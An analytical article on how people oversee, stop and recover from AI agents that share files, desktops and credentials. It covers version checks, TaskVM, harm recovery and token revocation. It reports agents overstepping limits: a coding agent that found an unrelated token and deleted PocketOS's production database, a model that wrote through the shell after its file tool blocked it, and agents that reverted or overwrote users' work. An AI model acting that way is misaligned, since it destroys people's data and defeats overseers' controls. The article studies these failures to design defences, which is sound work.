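An agent with a separate desktop may still work on the same files as the user. PC Gamer's *Apparently Windows 11 becoming agentic AI means letting the bots rummage through* quotes a definition of the workspace as a place where users "can grant agents access to your apps and files". If the agent and the user both open the contract spreadsheet, whoever saves last may overwrite the other's changes, unless the program merges them or checks versions. The agent also won't see edits that the user hasn't saved.

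Giving the agent its own session still seems the best default for long desktop tasks. It protects the user from stray keystrokes without relying on the model to avoid interfering or on every program to support background input. For a quick change to a document already open on the user's screen, an accessibility action is better because setting up a second session would be excessive.

### Editing the task instead of taking the pointer

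A person often seizes the pointer only because she wants a different result. If she could change the result that the agent is working towards, she wouldn't need the pointer. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a system called TaskVM for this purpose. Suppose a user wants to postpone a project briefing from Tuesday to Wednesday without touching a flight that she has already booked. TaskVM shows her the task as a set of values:

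| Item | Desired | Observed | Must stay as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | Wednesday | Wednesday | No |
| Team announcement | Wednesday | Tuesday | No |
| Flight booking | No change | Monday, 18:00 | Yes |

She can see that the agent has moved the calendar entry but not yet corrected the announcement. If a colleague now asks for Thursday, she changes the desired values, and the agent works out which clicks to make. TaskVM marks a change as done only after a separate model has checked new screenshots, even if the agent reports success.

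TaskVM handles changes made during a run with a form of fencing token, a number that increases with each pause or edit. If the agent is still preparing to type "Wednesday" when the user changes the date to Thursday, the system discards the old action before sending it.

Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 36 benchmark tasks. It met every requirement in 21, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly and 17 for one that planned first, all with the same model. Its three-task lead over the direct agent is small, especially since the team derived the task types from TaskVM's own design. TaskVM obeyed pause and stop commands in all 36 trials, but it took about nine minutes per task, compared with about four for the direct agent.

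In one study, 37 people used both TaskVM and a chat interface, both of which replayed the same recorded agent runs. Participants rated their ability to stop and redirect the agent at 5.7 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.4 with the chat. Their trust was also higher with TaskVM, at 5.5 compared with 4.4. But their interventions were no more successful. With each interface, 18 of 35 were correct at the end of the trial. TaskVM isn't clearly an improvement, because people who feel more in control without being more effective may watch the agent less carefully.

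The success scores are also odd because none of the 37 participants succeeded with both interfaces. Eighteen succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat, and one with neither. If success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both. The paper attributes the pattern to how individuals intervened, but which task people got, or in which order, seems a more likely cause. Either way, the scores are a poor basis for judging whether TaskVM helps people intervene.

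Fourteen participants from the earlier study came back to try TaskVM with a live model on their own tasks. Midway through a task, one told the agent to also ask a colleague about working overtime. The agent finished the original task and then asked the right person. Others ran into repeated actions and retry loops. This group had no chat interface for comparison, and its members were those whose workload TaskVM had reduced most in the earlier study.

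With TaskVM, the user doesn't need the pointer, but the agent still does, because by design it acts only through clicks and keystrokes that a person could make. It may also have to bring windows to the front to read them. On a shared desktop it would cause the same focus conflicts as any other agent, so it too would need its own session.

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines editable tasks with a separate place to carry them out. It addresses side tasks that run for hours while the user gives them a few seconds at a time. It distinguishes three things the user may want to do: *delegate* (state or revise a goal in words), *adjust* (use a control such as a pause button) and *check* (read the current state).

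Orvlet, a desktop prototype, runs tasks in an isolated background browser and shows each one as a small label at the edge of the screen. A user who is writing can ask for quiet music, keep typing, and later pause the music from its label without having to find the browser window or write another request. If the agent needs information from her, its question appears at the edge of the screen without taking keyboard focus.

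Jin and colleagues insist that a control must not silently change its meaning when the task changes, which is good advice for any stop button. But their paper offers only a position and a few scenarios, with no user study. The scenarios are playing music, showing clocks, counting a software project's stars and comparing share prices, and an agent's mistakes in these tasks would do little damage. Whether a few seconds of attention are enough to supervise an agent that changes files or sends messages remains untested.

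### Repairing the damage after an override

Stopping an agent or correcting its goal doesn't undo what it has already done. TaskVM sorts actions by how fully they can be repaired. An agent can clear a tick box on an unsubmitted form, but after a wrong announcement it can only send a correction. TaskVM labels a completed payment as irreversible instead of offering an undo button that won't work. Even for reversible actions, it restored the earlier state in only four of six benchmark trials.

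When several repairs are possible, someone has to choose one. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that installs a routine software update, which turns out to be malicious and enrols the computer in an attack on other machines. The agent could disconnect the network and kill the malicious program within seconds. It could also restore the last trusted backup, which may lose recent work, or wipe the disk, reinstall everything and replace every password.

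They define *harm recovery* as getting from a harmful state back to a safe one by a route that people would endorse. A recovery attempt τ is the sequence of states and actions from the harmful state to the final one, and R(τ) scores how good people would consider it. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected R(τ) among those that end in a safe state. The definition assumes that the harm has already been detected. This is a large assumption for an unattended agent, but after an override the user has usually just detected the harm herself, even if she doesn't yet know the extent of the damage.

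To find out what people value in a repair, the team had a language model write 775 scenarios and several repair plans. Twenty people with programming skills compared plans and explained their choices, which yielded eight criteria, including speed, focus, thoroughness, side effects and respect for the user's choices. A larger group then made 1,130 comparisons using these criteria. They generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones that would also prevent a recurrence.

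Li and colleagues trained a model on these judgments to predict which plan people would prefer. When something has gone wrong, the agent drafts several plans, the model ranks them, and the agent carries out the top-ranked one. For testing, the team built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on Ubuntu Linux computers where the harm has already happened, such as exposed personal data, lost files or a malicious program still running.

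Human judges preferred the repairs chosen this way, which scored 120 Elo points above the plain agent's and 45 above those of an agent that ranked its plans by the written criteria. On the usual scale of Elo, the chess rating system, these leads mean winning about 67% and 56% of comparisons, so the advantage over giving the agent the criteria is modest. The ratings also measure people's preferences, which may not match how often the computer ended up safe.

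The judges often disagreed about what makes a good repair. When two people rated the same pair of plans, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both plans were equally popular overall, two judges would agree about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that people have different priorities, and they leave adapting repairs to the individual for future work.

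They argue that relying on human operators to repair the damage won't scale as agents become more autonomous. But after an override, a person is already there, and asking her takes little effort. A latched override would block the agent's repairs as well as its mistakes, so she has to lift part of it before the agent can carry out any repairs. The harness could let the agent inspect the damage and draft plans while still locked out, show her the best two or three, and then permit only the actions in the plan she picks. If the agent had deleted mail, for example, she could let it restore messages from the trash but not delete any more.

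## Coding agents and people editing the same files

A person and a coding agent can overwrite each other's work even if they never act at the same moment. Each usually reads a file, edits it and saves the new version, which can erase anything the other saved after the file was read. Programmers call this a *lost update*.

### The lost update

Suppose a web shop keeps its delivery prices in one file. The standard fee is 5 euros, and a user asks an agent to add express delivery at twice the standard fee. While the agent is working, she raises the standard fee to 6 euros in her own editor.

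| Time | What happens | Version | Standard fee | Express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads the file | 7 | 5 euros | None |
| 10:00:20 | The user raises the fee and saves | 8 | 6 euros | None |
| 10:00:45 | The agent saves its copy of version 7 with express added | 9 | 5 euros | 10 euros |

The agent lowered the fee unintentionally when it saved a complete file containing the fee it had read 45 seconds earlier. No error appears, so the shop may charge the old fee for weeks. A fencing token wouldn't help, because both parties were allowed to write throughout.

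A version check does help. The agent's write is marked as based on version 7. The software that stores the file compares this with the current version, 8, and rejects the write. The agent then reads version 8, recalculates the express price and submits a new write based on version 8. This creates version 9, which has a standard fee of 6 euros and an express price of 12 euros.

The comparison and the write have to be a single step, or the user could save between them. The keyboard-focus check had the same problem. Ordinary files don't have version numbers, but a harness can compute a short fingerprint of a file's content when the agent reads it, then check that the content still matches before writing. The user's editor needs the same check, because a window she opened at version 7 could overwrite the agent's later changes. Many editors warn her but still let her save.

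### Locks and separate copies

Suppose instead that the agent locks the file when it reads it at 10:00:00, or that the two work on separate copies:

| Method | The user saves at 10:00:20 | The agent saves at 10:00:45 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | She has to wait | It succeeds | The agent may hold the lock for a long time |
| Lock that expires after 30 seconds | She has to wait 10 seconds | Its lock has expired, so something must refuse the write | Late writes still need a check |
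| Version check | She succeeds | The check refuses the write, and the agent tries again | The agent repeats some work |
| Separate copies | She succeeds in her copy | It succeeds in its copy | Someone has to merge the copies |

Locks work well in databases because databases normally hold them for milliseconds, but an agent may think for minutes between reading and writing. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a classic form of locking, in which each agent keeps all its locks until it finishes its task. On ten workloads where agents needed the same resources, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on average, each waiting for something that another held. Overall, they were only 4% faster than agents working one after another.

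Another disadvantage of locks is that when the agent holds one, the person who is supposed to be in charge can't correct the file until the agent finishes. She would need a way to break the lock, and the agent's next write would then need a version check anyway.

Developers more often use separate copies. Git, which most of them use to record versions of their code, can create a *worktree*, a second folder for the same project with its own working files. According to OpenAI's *Worktrees*, a user of the coding agent Codex can have it work in a worktree and later bring the work into her own folder. The worktree can start from her current branch, including uncommitted changes, but her later edits stay in her own folder.

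In the delivery price example, Git would merge the two copies by comparing each with version 7. If the two changed lines are far enough apart, it would take the new fee from the user's copy and the express line from the agent's. The merged file would keep both changes, with a standard fee of 6 euros and an express price of 10, but express would no longer cost twice the standard fee.

### What three command-line agents do

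Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested what happens to a concurrent edit in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, agents that run in a terminal and edit files in the user's project. Each run used a fresh, isolated container with no internet access, and all three tools used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. The tools ran without their interactive interface, so no person was working alongside them.

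In the first kind of run, a script replaced the model. The script made the tool read a file and then, after the file had changed, write a version based on the old content. These runs tested whether the software prevents a lost update when the model doesn't.

| Tool and version | Write with the tool's own file function | Write through the shell |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.289 | Refused | Overwrites the edit |
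| Codex CLI 0.160.0 | Overwrites the edit | Overwrites the edit |
| Gemini CLI 0.62.0 | Overwrites the edit | Overwrites the edit |

In the second kind, the real model decided what to do. It kept the concurrent edit in all 99 valid runs (30 with the agent's own notes and 69 with other files), either by rereading the file before writing or by adding its text at the end. The researchers excluded 12 other runs in which the write never completed.

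The two results are compatible because five of the six ways of writing had no protection, but this model compensated by rereading files. A user of Codex CLI or Gemini CLI therefore relies on the model to reread a file, and a different model may do so less often. Even if the 99 runs were a random sample of ordinary use, the true rate of lost edits could be almost 4%. The runs were also short test tasks, and in a long session the agent may write to a file it read half an hour earlier. Even if the agent rereads the file, an edit made in the short gap before it writes could still be lost.

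Claude Code's check covers only its own file function, so an agent can bypass it through the shell, just as it can bypass an approval gate. In another of the experiments, Gemini CLI's file function blocked writes outside the project folder. The model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the function had blocked it. Nobody has shown that an agent would do the same after a blocked stale write, but it could. A check on the file itself, or on every process that can write to it, would prevent this.

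A user who stops the agent before she edits anything may find that its background programs keep running, as in OpenClaw. When Li and colleagues used Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task, the tool reported success but the program kept running. Codex CLI did stop the program, and Gemini CLI had no tool for this. All three also resume a session from its saved record without checking where the record's contents came from.

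### Rules for the model and checks in the tool

An agent can also remove a person's changes on purpose, because it takes them for a mess to clean up. In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a developer complained that whenever he changed, added or moved files while Codex CLI was working, it restored them to the previous commit, the last version saved in Git. This is one user's account, but an agent in the Figma study similarly put back elements that designers had moved. A version check may not help, since the agent can read the latest file and still decide to undo the change.

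OpenAI now instructs the model never to revert changes it did not make unless the user explicitly asks, and explains that those changes are the user's, according to a copy of the instructions published by Tech Dev Notes. *feat: clarify that gpt-5-codex should not amend commits unless requested*, a change to the instructions for an earlier model, is more detailed. The agent should read such changes carefully and work with them if they are in files it has recently worked on, and ignore them if they are in unrelated files. It must not use Git commands that discard work, such as `git reset --hard`, unless the user has requested or approved them.

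The same version tells the model to stop immediately and ask the user when it notices unexpected changes while it is working. This could interrupt a user every time she saves a file while editing alongside the agent. Stopping is still a sensible default when the agent can't tell whether a change came from the user, another agent or a program. The user could avoid most of these questions by telling the agent in advance which files she intends to edit.

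Developers write similar rules themselves. In *Agent rules for git*, steipete (2025) tells agents to revert a file only if they made the change or the user asked for the revert. Agents must also ask before deleting a file to get rid of an error message, because another agent may still be editing a neighbouring file.

These rules depend on the model following them. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes checks that the software applies. Claude Code's Edit tool replaces one piece of text with another. The old text must appear in the file exactly as the agent gives it, and only once unless the agent asks to replace every occurrence.

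Until version 2.1.208, Claude Code refused any edit to a file that had changed since the agent read it. It now allows the edit if the text being replaced still matches the current file, so a spelling correction elsewhere in the file doesn't block it. In the delivery example, the agent could replace the line `express = none` with `express = 10` without changing the user's new fee. An attempt to replace `fee = 5` would fail because that text is gone.

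But the relaxed check also accepts the wrong express price. Claude Code adds a note to the result saying that the file contains other changes, so that the agent will reread it before making edits that depend on the surrounding text. By then the wrong price is already in the file, and whether the agent corrects it depends, again, on the model. The older, stricter rule would have made the agent read the new fee before making the edit.

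| Protection | Who applies it |
|---|---|
| Codex: do not revert changes you did not make | The model |
| Codex: stop and ask about unexpected changes | The model |
| Codex: do not let two sessions change the same files | The user |
| Codex: work in a separate worktree | Codex and Git, if the user selects it |
| Claude Code: the old text must match the current file | The Edit tool |
| Claude Code: refuse to write a file based on an outdated reading | The file-writing tool |

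The third rule comes from OpenAI's advice to people who run several Codex sessions at once. The two kinds of protection complement each other. A tool can reliably compare text, a check that a model may skip, but only the model can judge whether a change was deliberate.

### When the text merges and the program breaks

The express price error was in one small file, where a careful reader might notice it. In a larger program, the two changes are often in different files. Suppose the agent reads a function for refunding customers in `payments.py` before writing a call to it in `support.py`. Meanwhile, the user changes the function's *signature*, the line that defines which values it expects, so that it takes cents instead of euros.

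```python
# payments.py, as the agent read it
def refund(order, euros): ...

# payments.py, after the user's change
def refund(order, cents): ...

# support.py, written by the agent
refund(order, 20)
```

The agent meant to refund 20 euros, but the customer will get 20 cents. Git merges the two files without a conflict because the user and the agent edited different lines. A version check on `support.py` also passes, since only the agent has changed that file. Python accepts the call because the function still takes two values. If the user had instead added a third required value, the program would at least have failed with an error at the first refund request. A test would catch the wrong amount only if it compared the refund with what the customer was owed.

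*Code as Agent Harness*, a survey by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), concludes that existing systems often synchronize files but not the assumptions behind them. It proposes that every action declare what it read, what it will change and what it assumes. For example, if an agent's edit declared the assumption "refund takes euros", a user's change that broke this assumption would count as a conflict even if the files merged cleanly. Fu and colleagues describe this as an open problem. Much of the difficulty is that neither people nor models reliably write down their assumptions.

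### Checking everything the agent has read

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, present STORM, a system that catches the refund error without anyone having to state an assumption. STORM gives every file a version number and records which version of each file an agent has read. It accepts a write only if

v_read(g) = v_now(g) for every file g that the agent has read.

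If the agent read `payments.py` at version 4 and the file is now at version 5, STORM refuses the write to `support.py`, even though `support.py` has not changed. STORM returns the current content of the target file and a list of the outdated files, plus a comparison of the old and new text if the target file itself has changed. The agent can then read the new signature and write `refund(order, 2000)`. After a refusal, STORM briefly reserves the target file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

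If the agent instead saves its call first and the user changes the function a minute later, the agent's write was valid at the time, but her save breaks the call. STORM would have to check what she had read to refuse her save. Only a test or a fresh reading of the code would reveal the error.

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark in which agents write missing code for 16 software projects. Four agents worked at once under a manager agent. The table shows the average share of existing tests passed per project.

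| Model | One agent | Several agents in worktrees | Several agents with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat worktrees with all three models, which supports finding conflicts early instead of at the merge. A single agent did better than STORM with two of the three models, although STORM passed more tests in total with every model because it did well on large projects. The benefit may not come from the version check alone, because agents using STORM also saw each other's work as it appeared and left comments explaining what their code was for.

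With Sonnet, the team also tried instructing agents to keep to their own files. This scored 65.4%, about the same as worktrees. Liu and colleagues report that agents often broke the rule and silently overwrote each other's work. This is a reason for caution about relying on written rules, even though gpt-6.1-sol kept every edit in the tests of the command-line tools.

Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, a system that warns an agent of a conflict instead of refusing its write. When one agent changes something that another has read, CoAgent notifies the second agent, which decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the steps that depended on it. For example, the agent can carry on if somebody corrects a comment in `payments.py`, but if somebody changes the refund function to take cents, the agent corrects one call and keeps the rest of its work.

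In ten workloads, Lyu and colleagues tested a standard method that checks for conflicts at the end of a task and restarts the agent if it finds one. It was slower than letting the agents work one after another and used 83% more tokens, the units of text that models process and users pay for. Compared with working one after another, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast, used 15% more tokens, and came within 5% on correctness. Without any coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded. CoAgent's weak point is that it relies on agents to judge whether notifications are relevant. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, misjudged this in 5% of trials.

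Both teams tested their systems only with agents, and each system would need changes before a person could work alongside them. A person's editor doesn't send her changes to STORM, so STORM would have to watch the files for them. People also save unfinished work, often automatically every few seconds. If an agent has read thirty files and a person is typing in one of them, STORM could reject nearly everything the agent writes. STORM's reservations could also prevent her from saving her own file.

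CoAgent fixes an order for the agents at the start and can undo and reapply their changes to preserve it. This is reasonable between agents but not when one of the changes is the user's, because she has no place in that order and would not expect software to undo her edit. CoAgent's notifications seem better to borrow. A harness could wait until the user has stopped typing for a few seconds, then tell the agent what she changed, and never undo her change automatically. If the agent attempts a write that is hard to reverse, such as a change to a live database, the harness should still refuse it until the agent has read the latest version.

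### How people supervise coding agents

These protections matter more when the user isn't watching each edit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code by default asks for approval before it changes files or runs commands, and that users tire of these requests and stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's oversight of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. According to figures reported by Blockchain News, new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message.

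The two trends are consistent, because a user who approves every step can reject a bad one and so has less need to interrupt. Once she lets the agent run, interrupting is her main way to correct it. The Decoder stresses that the increase in interruptions is small, which is also fair, since even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time or what prompted them.

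The approval data also do not show that experience causes the change. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, so these are unusually heavy users who may have worked differently from the start. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's partial reprint of the study, includes Anthropic's caveat that people may simply be changing the default setting to suit their preferences.

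Lost updates can happen more easily during longer turns. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, about the same as in the delivery example, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarizes the study. The longest turns, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. A user is unlikely to leave her project untouched for that long, so she most needs a version check or a separate worktree for long turns.

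Manual approval doesn't remove the problem and can make it worse. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's permission prompts stay open until the user answers. A user may see a proposed change, fix something else in the same file, and approve the change an hour later, when it is based on an old version of the file. After approval and immediately before writing, a harness should therefore check whether the file has changed since the agent read it and, if so, show her the proposed change again.

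## Shared accounts and credentials: the PocketOS deletion

A version check blocks out-of-date writes, but it does not block an up-to-date request that nobody wanted. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, one such request deleted the production database of PocketOS on 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and customer records. The coding agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, sent the request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database.

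### How the agent reached the production database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database's files. To do so, it searched for an API token, a secret string that a program sends with each request in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the job.

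Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for his services and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a `volumeDelete` command with the token and the volume's ID, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. This also deleted the volume's backups.

Crane says this took nine seconds. He doesn't say when the nine seconds began, but the agent must have searched for a token before the deletion, and that search was probably the last moment when stopping the agent could have helped.

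When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it said it had guessed that only staging would be affected. The guess is plausible, since the command contained a volume ID but no environment. But the agent wrote this explanation afterwards, so it's weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent also cited a rule against destructive commands, which Crane presents as proof that written rules failed. As quoted, the rule covers destructive *git* commands, and this was a request to a cloud service. A careful reader would still have understood that the rule's purpose applied here, but broader wording might have worked better.

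### Who had given the token so much power

Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no scopes and that each one gives full control. Railway disagrees. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that narrower tokens existed and that the one involved here had the broadest access available. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

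The types of token in Railway's *Public API* show that each side is partly right:

| Token | What it covers | What the agent could have done with it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything its owner can do | Delete the production database, as it did |
| Workspace | One group of projects | The same, if production was in that group |
| Project | One environment of one project | Nothing in production, if the token was for staging |

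A project token for staging would have prevented the deletion. But Crane needed his token to manage web addresses, which customers probably use to reach the production system, so he might have chosen a project token for production. Railway's three token types limit where a token works but not what it can do there, and the documentation doesn't mention a project token that can change addresses but not delete storage. Railway also supports OAuth, a standard that lets users grant an outside program specific permissions, though few people would set that up for a personal script.

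Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described the cause to ABC News as a rogue customer AI that had been "granted a fully permission API token". Crane says that nobody granted the agent the token and that it found it on a disk it could read. One user in a forum thread started by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, thought that customers would be fine as long as they kept production keys out of random files. That is good advice, but Crane thought the token he had stored was a key for web addresses.

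### What Railway recovered and what it changed

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

On Sunday Crane reported that the data was back. Both he and Cooper said the recovery came 30 minutes after the two of them had been in touch, which was about two days after the deletion. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's command had also marked the customer's backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), published by Tom's Hardware, describes the recovery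 as apparently complete. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Railway already knew that deletions through its API, like the agent's, were immediate, while deletions in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects, took effect only after 48 hours. Another customer, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, had deleted the wrong production volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the deletion was permanent.

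That earlier case also weakens the argument in Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) that people, unlike agents, hesitate before a bad command. The customer of 13 April reports having picked the wrong volume while trying to fix a conflict between two. Agents probably make this mistake more often because they issue more commands, but the missing delay was dangerous for everyone.

Railway now delays API deletions by 48 hours as well, and delays deleting the backups. Abdelwahab also promised to review again how customers create tokens. According to the current documentation, an account token can still do anything its owner can. A token like Crane's could therefore still start the deletion of a production database, but the owner would have two days to cancel it.

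### Why a stop would have come too late

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but even stopping the agent one second after Railway had carried out the command would have saved nothing, because the first wrong action did all the damage. In the OpenClaw mailbox, by contrast, a working stop in the first minute would have saved most of the mail. To prevent a loss like the one at PocketOS, narrower permissions or an approval step must block the command before it runs, or the service must make it reversible.

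An approval prompt in the code editor might not have prevented the deletion. It would have shown Crane a command that identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and he could easily have approved it thinking it was a staging volume. Railway was in a better position to ask for confirmation, because it could have shown the volume's name, its environment and the service using it. A check at Railway also covers every route to the database, unlike an approval gate in a framework.

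Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. His examples are typing the volume's name and confirming by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't work, since an agent that can send the command can also send the name. Email fails too if the agent has access to the mailbox. A prompt on the owner's phone, such as a text message, is the safest option, but it blocks automated clean-up jobs that run at night.

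### Delayed deletion

A delay needs no attention in advance and changes nothing for the program that sends the command. In an earlier article, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab describes how it works in the dashboard:

1. Railway checks that the user is an administrator and, if she has set up two-factor login, asks for the second factor.
2. It marks the volume with the time at which deletion is due.
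3. It emails the project's administrators.
4. It waits 48 hours for someone to cancel.
5. If someone does, it restores the volume. Otherwise it deletes the data for good.

This would have cut PocketOS's disruption from two days to the time it took to find the email and cancel the deletion. The system would still have been down during that time if the database loses its storage as soon as the countdown starts.

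The length of the delay also matters. The agent deleted the database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed at once because his customers depend on the system every day. If the agent had deleted an archive that people open once a month, everyone likely to notice could have been away until Monday. A week would be a safer default for data that costs little to keep, although longer delays are awkward when a company has to erase personal data promptly.

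The waiting step can also end early. In the simplified code Abdelwahab published, a cancellation restores the volume, but any other new instruction ends the wait and lets the permanent deletion go ahead. He doesn't specify who may send such an instruction. If the credential that starts a deletion can also skip the delay, an agent trying to free up the space may do both.

The delay also doesn't cover every way of destroying data. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a database volume. The reply was that a deleted volume has a grace period, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it instead. According to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, wiping a volume still deletes all its backups, and only copies exported elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. Railway suggests storing these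 copies in a separate Railway bucket or outside Railway. Only copies outside Railway are safe from an agent with an account token, because the token probably gives access to the bucket too.

### Revoking a token and waiting for it to expire

If the agent's harness does not respond to a stop command, or nobody knows which computer it is running on, the owner can still revoke the agent's credential. Revocation takes effect at the service, so it does not require the agent's cooperation, but it often takes longer than it appears to.

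With OAuth, a program usually receives two tokens after the user approves its access. It sends the *access token* with every request. When the access token expires, the program uses the *refresh token* to get a new one from the login server. According to *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold* (Mohammad, 2024), access tokens in Entra ID, Microsoft's login system for organizations, typically last 60 to 90 minutes, and refresh tokens last 14 days or more.

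Now suppose an agent makes 10 calls a minute to a document service, and the user cancels only its refresh token:

- **10:00** The agent gets an access token that is valid until 11:00.
- **10:01** The user notices a mistake and cancels the refresh token.
- **10:01 to 11:00** The document service keeps accepting the access token. It reads the expiry time in the token and doesn't ask the login server whether anything has changed.
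- **11:00** The access token expires. The agent asks for a new one, and the login server refuses.

The agent made 590 calls after the cancellation, and the worst case was 600. If the user cancels at a random moment, the access token has half an hour left on average, enough time for 300 calls. With a fencing token, the service could have refused the agent's calls from 10:01.

Administrators can run into this gap in an emergency. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes an administrator who disables a suspicious account and revokes its refresh tokens, but the existing access token keeps working for up to 90 minutes. The article is about stolen tokens, but the service would accept an agent's token for just as long.

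### Faster ways to withdraw access

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way for a program to notify the login server that it no longer needs a token. The program that holds the token sends the request, so the standard mainly suits software that is working properly and signing out. A harness holds the tokens, so it could send the request when the user presses Stop.

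According to a late draft edited by Lodderstedt, a revoked token stops working immediately, although in practice the revocation may reach some servers later than others. If the program revokes a refresh token, the draft strongly recommends, but does not require, that the login server also cancel the access tokens belonging to that refresh token, if the server supports this. A cancelled access token still works at any service that checks only the expiry time.

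A service can close the gap by checking the token with the login server on every call. This adds a request to each call and makes the service unusable whenever the login server is down.

Microsoft's answer is *continuous access evaluation*, in which the login server notifies services of important events, such as an administrator revoking a user's tokens. The service then refuses the old access token and tells the program to get a new one. Microsoft aims for instant enforcement but warns that a notification may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Without these notifications, Microsoft says, access to Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, can continue for up to an hour, even after someone has deleted the account.

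The program, which here means the agent's harness, must also support continuous access evaluation. Without that support, it gets an ordinary token that lasts an hour by default. With it, the access token can last up to 28 hours, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, because events are supposed to end it when necessary. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. Revocation is faster when everything works but takes much longer if an event gets lost.

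| How the service learns of the revocation | Longest delay | Calls at 10 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| It asks the login server at every call | Close to none | Only those in flight |
| It receives an event, at Microsoft's slowest | 15 minutes | 150 |
| It waits for a 60-minute token to expire | 60 minutes | 600 |
| It waits for a 90-minute token to expire | 90 minutes | 900 |
| It misses the event for a 28-hour token | 28 hours | 16,800 |

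The last row is a worst case, and nothing suggests that lost events are common. Even the 600 calls may do no harm if the agent can only read documents. But an agent that can delete a database could do so with its first call, so shortening a token's lifetime is no substitute for limiting its permissions.

Many credentials, including Crane's token, stay valid until somebody deletes them. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) reports that in October 2026, after intruders may have read customers' stored secrets, Railway invalidated all API and project tokens created before the incident. A service can therefore cut off every such token centrally, but doing so also breaks every customer's legitimate scripts.

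### What an agent does when its token stops working

When someone revokes an agent's token, the agent sees its next request fail with a login error. The PocketOS deletion also began with a credential problem, and the agent responded by searching for another credential and using it. Revoking a token to stop an agent could therefore prompt it to do the same, particularly if it can read a disk that holds other tokens.

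If the user can reach the harness, it is safer to stop it before revoking the token. She should then check the accounts for every other credential on the same machine, since the agent may have used any of them. If she can't reach the harness, she has to revoke the token first and accept the risk. A developer can reduce that risk in advance by having the harness end the run after a login error instead of passing the error to the model, which may try to work around it.

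### When the person and the agent use the same login

All of this assumes that the agent has its own tokens, but often it doesn't. Suppose a bookkeeper gives an agent her own username and password for the company's accounting system, and the agent starts sending wrong invoices.

First, she can't lock the agent out of the account without locking herself out too. If an administrator revokes the account's refresh tokens, she has to log in again on her laptop and phone. The agent also has to log in again, but it still has her password, so she has to change that as well. Until the agent's last access token expires, it may keep working while she is locked out.

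Afterwards she can't tell from the log what the agent did, because every invoice carries her name. She could compare the log's times with the agent's transcript, but this fails if they were both working that morning, and an agent's account of its actions may be wrong. If a customer disputes an invoice, she has no independent proof that she didn't send it.

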